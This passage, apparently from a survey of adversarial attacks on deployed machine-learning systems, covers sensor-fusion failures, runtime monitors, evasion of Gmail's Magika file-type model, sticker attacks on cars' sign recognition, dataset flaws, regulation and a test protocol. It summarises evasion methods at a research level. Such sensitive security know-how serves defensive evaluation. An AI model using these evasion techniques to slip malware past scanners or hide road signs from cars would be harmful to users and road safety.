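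Redundant sensors help most when an attack on one doesn't affect the others. Suppose an attacker can fool a camera 30% of the time and a radar 30% of the time, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, hiding a real obstacle requires fooling both sensors, which works 9% of the time, while creating a false one requires fooling at least one, which works 51% of the time. If the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, the two figures swap. Adding a second sensor makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely, unless a third sensor can settle the disagreement.

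Sensors may not fail independently either. Zhang and colleagues describe an object that fools a camera and a laser scanner at once, and an attack on the scanner alone that makes the scanner's data dominate the combined result. They also found that only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against combined sensors, so there is little evidence on whether combining sensors protects against these attacks. At a water plant, an attacker who compromises one controller may be able to falsify the readings from every sensor connected to it.

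Safe fallback states, such as stopping the car or shutting down a pump, are useful when the system can't determine which inputs are correct. But stopping was the attacker's goal in Choi's example, and in many of the *ControlLoc* runs the harm was an unnecessary emergency stop. On a fast road, the driver behind may not react in time. Shutting down a pump may prevent one tank from overflowing but leave another empty. An attacker can therefore exploit a fallback in the same way they can exploit a system that fails closed.

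A runtime monitor checks the planned action and takes over if it looks dangerous. Like the safety monitor for the mobile network, it needs some information that the attacker hasn't falsified. If the monitor and the planner both rely on a camera that has missed the stop sign, the monitor will approve the decision to keep driving. Separate emergency braking based on radar doesn't rely on the camera, but *ControlLoc* points out that it can't prevent needless braking, and cites only a 27% reduction in injury claims with such systems in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues add that checks on control software work best against large or lasting deviations and may miss subtle ones.

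The monitor also has to act early enough for the car to stop in time. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 10.3 metres to stop. If the monitor waits for six frames at 20 frames a second to confirm a danger, the car travels another 3.3 metres before braking. A monitor that reacts after one frame saves most of that distance, but a single false detection then makes the car brake.

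## Tests on deployed systems

Researchers tested most of the attacks and defences described so far on recorded data, in simulators or on equipment they had set up themselves. Both can behave differently in a product, which may have other safeguards whose workings outsiders don't know. Few researchers have tested such products, but recent studies of Gmail and of cars on sale in the United States report their results in some detail.

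### A ladder of realism

Tests fall roughly into five steps, each closer to real use than the one before.

| Step | What the attacker changes | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors from a public dataset | Numbers in a table | Whether anyone could produce the input |
| Replayed recordings | Captured packets, messages or video | How the network, target or driver would respond |
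| Laboratory testbed | Live traffic or signals on the researchers' own equipment | Other users and a vendor's extra safeguards |
| Commercial product | Inputs to a system on sale | Everyday conditions, and usually the reason for the result |
| Live service | Inputs to a system in daily use | Usually the reason for the result |

The TabularBench scores belong at the first step, and the timing attacks on industrial traffic belong at the second. The jamming experiments and the live attack at the Singapore water plant reached the third.

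Lower steps are better for some purposes. With a public dataset, a researcher can give the attacker a full copy of the model and run a million attacks overnight, which is a good way to find out that a defence is broken. But a successful attack under these conditions doesn't show that anyone could carry it out in practice. A failed attack on a commercial product also doesn't show that the product would resist an attacker who knew more about it.

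The reviews' counts suggest that very few studies reach the upper of these five steps, although the reviews don't sort papers this way. Of the 201 intrusion-detection studies that Verkerken and colleagues examined in 2026, only 12 had collected their own traffic from a real network. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models in security, finance and other fields. All 53 measured whether the attack fooled the model, and 44 considered whether the altered records were feasible. Only 19 tested the attack against any defence, 15 of them against just one. Only one study measured success by a practical result, the money a bank lost.

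Tests on real systems are a little more common at the top security conferences. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading conferences from 2019 to 2021, about 20% included such tests. But 63% used image data, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Gmail's most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment, so Gmail first runs a quick check for known malware. Software then identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs. Magika, a neural network, does part of this routing. It reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end.

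In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, the model that routes files to malware scanners in Gmail, instead of the scanners themselves. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine it. Google had published Magika as open-source software with the same weights that Gmail used, so the usual objection that real attackers don't have the model didn't apply.

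The attack on Magika, adapted from one on language models, uses gradients to pick promising replacements for individual bytes, tries them, and keeps the one that raises the error most. The test set had 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. When the attack could alter any byte, changing five made Magika misclassify about 90% of the files.

Many of those files would no longer have opened, because a PDF needs a particular header and other formats contain pointers and checksums. Nasr and colleagues therefore restricted the changes to places that don't affect how a file works, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. With this restriction, changing 13 bytes succeeded 90% of the time across seven common formats, and larger changes always succeeded. Thirteen bytes is under 1% of what Magika reads, and a far smaller share of most files.

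Getting malware through Gmail took more work. Gmail blocks files ending in .exe and seems to send anything ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. With Gmail's permission, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, altered it so that Magika and simpler file-type tools would misidentify it, and removed its extension. Gmail delivered it to a second account of their own. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, but on other systems the victim might have to put the extension back.

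The 90% figure is therefore the rate at which Magika misroutes files, and the share of malware that would reach a victim could be much lower. The full attack was demonstrated with one PDF. The account gives no result for the same PDF sent with its original bytes but no extension, so it's hard to say how much of the success came from fooling Magika.

### The defence that Google adopted

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a private version of Magika that attackers couldn't fool by studying the public one. Retraining the model from a different random start cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack from about 90% to 35%. But training several surrogate models and looking for changes that fooled all of them reversed most of that drop. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads failed in the same way, because an attacker who trained enough surrogates could raise the success rate above 90%.

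Adversarial training did worse here than its reputation in image research suggests. Training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered almost always succeeded. The researchers dropped the method, partly because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users.

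The defence that worked best scrambles the input with a secret key. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that mixes each block of 16 bytes over several rounds. One round preserves enough of the pattern for a model trained on scrambled files to recognise their types. The full number of rounds would make the result look random, so the model could learn nothing from it. An attacker who trained 512 surrogate models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses it in Gmail.

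This defence would do poorly in a standard academic test, because an attacker with the key and the model can still compute useful gradients. It satisfies the cryptographers' rule that only the key should need to be secret, at least against attacks built on surrogate models, but replacing a leaked key would require retraining the model. An attacker can also do without surrogates by opening a Gmail account, which anyone can do, sending files to it and seeing which ones arrive. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a long search of this kind could succeed.

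The method probably won't carry over to flow records. File types differ in so many bytes that a model can still tell them apart after some scrambling. But in a flow record, the size of a number matters, and encryption would make 24 packets look no closer to 25 than to 25,000.

### Road signs and cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that adversarial signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked whether published attacks work on commercial cars in general. Some of them also worked on the stop-sign simulations in the previous section.

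The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from a different leading brand. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign. They had no access to the cars' own software, so they designed each attack on surrogate models, once on each of two models. They drove each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model three times.

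Two of the 30 worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other models. One of the original papers had reported fooling a commercial car, but that attack failed on all four cars here.

This is good evidence that published success rates don't carry over to products, but weaker evidence that any particular car is safe. If an attack fails in three independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles an hour on an empty rooftop car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of such systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems high,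 because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

### What the cars remembered

The researchers found one possible reason for the failures. They displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

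A hiding attack on such a car has to work every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once. Suppose the car has m chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds at chance j with probability xⱼ. The probabilities of success are then

hiding: x₁ · x₂ · … · xₘ

creating: 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₘ).

With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding works 3% of the time and creating works 97%, although the average success rate per frame is the same. The table shows the results of this calculation for the three hiding attacks, averaged over several speeds and memory times. In the last two columns, the attacker doesn't have the target model, and the figures are averages over six models.

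| Attack | Success per frame, with the model | Estimated success on the whole approach | Success per frame, without the model | Estimated success on the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The estimates treat each chance as independent, which is rarely true of a sticker, so the real success rates could be higher. In the road tests, every combination either worked all three times or failed all three times, which is consistent with the chances not being independent.

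Memory also can't explain all the attacks' failures. The one car that didn't keep detected stop signs in memory resisted every attack, while the car that the two attacks fooled did keep them. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably matter at least as much. Attacks that create false signs may be more dangerous than those that hide real ones, since memory makes false signs easier to create. One such attack had an estimated success rate of 64.2% without access to the target model, but the tests on the four cars covered only hiding attacks.

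### Documented incidents

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, counts 57 real-world case studies in it. In 2026, MITRE moved the catalogue to monthly releases and added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones (MITRE, 2026).

An attack described as "real-world" may be a security test rather than a crime. In one entry, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, a red team (security staff who attack a system to test it) attacked a Microsoft Azure service. The team already had the target model and its data, prepared adversarial examples offline, and used them successfully on the production system. This is evidence that such attacks can work on a live service, but the team had access to the model and data that an outsider would lack.

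In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, and found that many involved no malicious attacker. One of the more serious cases involved Cylance's antivirus product. Researchers worked out which harmless files it was set to trust and copied text from them into malware, which the product then accepted. Cylance sold the software to home users, so anyone could take it apart. Raff and colleagues regard this as one of the few cases where a robust model is needed.

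They also calculate when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are adversarial, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of a successful attack. Ignoring the cost of training, their equation implies that the robust model pays off only if it loses less accuracy than

z = p · A · cₐ / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐ · p].

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and one input in 10,000 is adversarial. If a successful attack is as harmful as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy before it does more harm than the ordinary model. If a successful attack is a thousand times as harmful, it can lose 8.6 points, slightly more than image models typically lose through adversarial training. Companies that process similar traffic could therefore reasonably reach opposite decisions. The calculation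 favors robust models because it assumes that attacks always fool the ordinary model but fool the robust one only as often as it errs on ordinary inputs.

At least one ATLAS entry does involve real criminals. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* describes fake login pages in the logs of a commercial detector. In July 2022, that detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. A manual check of about half found 100 that looked like attempts to evade it, mostly with blurred or cropped logos and restyled company names. None clearly used gradients, though it's nearly impossible to tell from a finished page how it was made. The check couldn't find the most successful pages, because the detector would have classified those as harmless with high confidence.

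### Why such tests are scarce

None of these cases involves a commercial network intrusion detector or a vehicle bus monitor, and published tests of either are very hard to find. The studies of Gmail and the four cars show some of the reasons why.

Researchers first need access to the system. Nasr and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google, had the Gmail team's cooperation. An outsider who sends malware through someone else's service may be breaking the law or the terms of use, and a licence for security software may forbid publishing test results. Wang and colleagues could test the cars only as black boxes, and their agreements with the manufacturers prevented them from naming the car that had failed.

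Safety and cost limit the number of runs. Each test of a car needs a driver, an empty site and similar lighting, so the researchers stopped at three runs per combination. Testing a working factory or water plant could interrupt production or damage equipment, and a mobile operator is unlikely to let anyone degrade a network that carries emergency calls.

Live traffic is also unlabeled, so nobody knows whether a detector was right to call a connection benign unless someone investigates. Researchers can add attacks and count how many the detector catches, but they can't be sure how many of its other alarms are false. Because the traffic contains private information, others can rarely check the result. Nasr and colleagues couldn't release Google's training data, and they withheld their attack code to keep it from criminals.

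*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the standard threat model discourages work on whole systems by isolating the model from the system around it, so most published defences change only the model. The paper suggests asking whether an attack depends on a larger failure, such as a weak password or a lack of monitoring. For the jamming detector, this would mean examining the permissions on the shared database.

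### Flaws in intrusion datasets

Because tests on real systems are rare, most conclusions rest on public datasets, some of which have serious faults. *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a 2025 survey, cites critiques of the traffic that Lincoln Laboratory prepared for the US military in 1998 and 1999. In one, Mahoney and Chan found a difference in a counter that each router lowers by one as a packet passes. It was 126 or 253 in most attack packets and 127 or 254 in most normal ones, so a detector could score well by learning this quirk of the simulation.

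Such a clue can distort a robustness test in either direction. The detector looks robust if the attack isn't allowed to change the counter, but looks hopeless if the attack can defeat it by changing the counter by one. Neither result shows how the detector would perform on a real network.

Newer datasets have faults too. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen reported in 2021 that the software behind CICIDS17 often split one connection into two records. It ended the first record at the first packet that signaled a close and put the remaining packets in a new one. The leftover record could carry an attack label even though it held only a few routine closing packets, so a test would count a reasonable verdict of "benign" as an error. Their corrections changed more than a fifth of the original traffic records.

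Studies are also hard to compare. The 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed used 61 datasets, more than half of which appeared in only one study. Twelve date from before 2010, and the oldest, a set of iris flower measurements, dates from 1936. Thirty-four of the studies used only one or two datasets, so a quirk in one dataset could account for much of a study's result.

### When the attack is too weak

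A defence can also look strong because the software used to attack it is poor. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which tests the attacks themselves. It ran 102 attack implementations, each with the same computing budget, against nine image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

AttackBench records the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each perturbation size. It then gives each attack an optimality score, which measures how close the attack comes to these results over the whole range of sizes. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any size.

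Different implementations of the same attack can score very differently. APGD, an improved version of PGD and part of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART, another popular library. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the error function that the attack is designed to raise. A researcher who used the weaker version would report a higher robust accuracy for the same model.

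AttackBench covers only images. The problem is probably worse for network traffic, where an attack must also repair dependent features and discard invalid records, and mistakes in these steps make the attack fail more often. A detector may then seem robust because the attack software wrongly discarded valid records that would have evaded it.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes measures, "where appropriate", against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The article does not specify any attacks, perturbation budgets or minimum scores, and leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies.

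The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Companies should check the amended timetable before planning around either set of dates.

Many intrusion detectors probably fall outside Article 15. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A model that keeps the pressure in a water network within safe limits is more likely to count as a safety component. The Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle approval law, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates that law.

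The main cybersecurity rule for vehicles is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker must assess the risks to each vehicle type, have measures to detect and prevent attacks, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the vehicle's security before approval. The regulation lists forged messages among the threats to consider. It doesn't specify a test with adversarial examples, and it doesn't apply in the United States, where Wang and colleagues tested their cars.

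A company could therefore run a single weak attack from a poor library and present the result as evidence under either law. An authority might accept or reject that evidence, depending on how closely its staff examined it.

### A test protocol

A more useful test would start on recorded data, where attacks are quick to run, and take only the defences that survive to a testbed and then to the finished product. Its designers should fix the pass marks in advance and take these steps:

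1. Describe the attacker's access, using the five parts of the threat model given earlier, along with limits on time and queries. Test at least two attackers. One knows nothing and relies on blind changes, different tools and altered timing. The other knows the model and the defence completely, apart from any secret keys.
2. Make changes only through things the attacker controls, such as commands, packets, bus messages or printed stickers. Send them through the real system, and check that each attack still does its job. Report how many attempts failed this check.
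3. Confirm that the attack software works. It should defeat an undefended model almost completely, and larger changes should never make it less successful. Compare two implementations, and add a search that doesn't use gradients.
4. Measure false alarms on several weeks of the operator's own traffic, with and without the defence. Report alarms per day and the share that are true at the real rate of attacks.
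5. Measure response times on the hardware the product will use, at full load, while an attacker tries to slow it down. Include the time to collect data and act on the answer. Report the longest time, the share of missed deadlines and the longest run of misses, along with a calculated upper limit if the design allows one.
6. Measure what happens to the whole system, and compare it with the same run without an attack. Include the harm from false alarms and from any fallback, such as an emergency stop.

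The table shows what the results might cover for two of the systems.

| | Detector on a company network | Detector on a CAN bus |
|---|---|---|
| Informed attacker | Has a copy of the model and the defence | Has taken apart a car of the same model |
| Valid changes | Tool settings, padding, delays | Contents and timing of forged messages |
| Check that the attack works | The password guesses reach the server | The receiving unit acts on the forged value |
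| False alarms | Per day, and the share that are true | Per hour of driving |
| Response time | Longest queue at the busiest time | Slowest answer on a full bus |
| Harm | Accounts opened before anyone responds | Change in speed or stopping distance |

The number of runs matters as much as what is measured. Thirty independent runs without a successful attack show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 10%, whereas three such runs show only that it is below 63%. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one benign record in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent benign records without a false alarm. Records from the same computer tend to be similar, so in practice the tester would need many more, from different machines and days.
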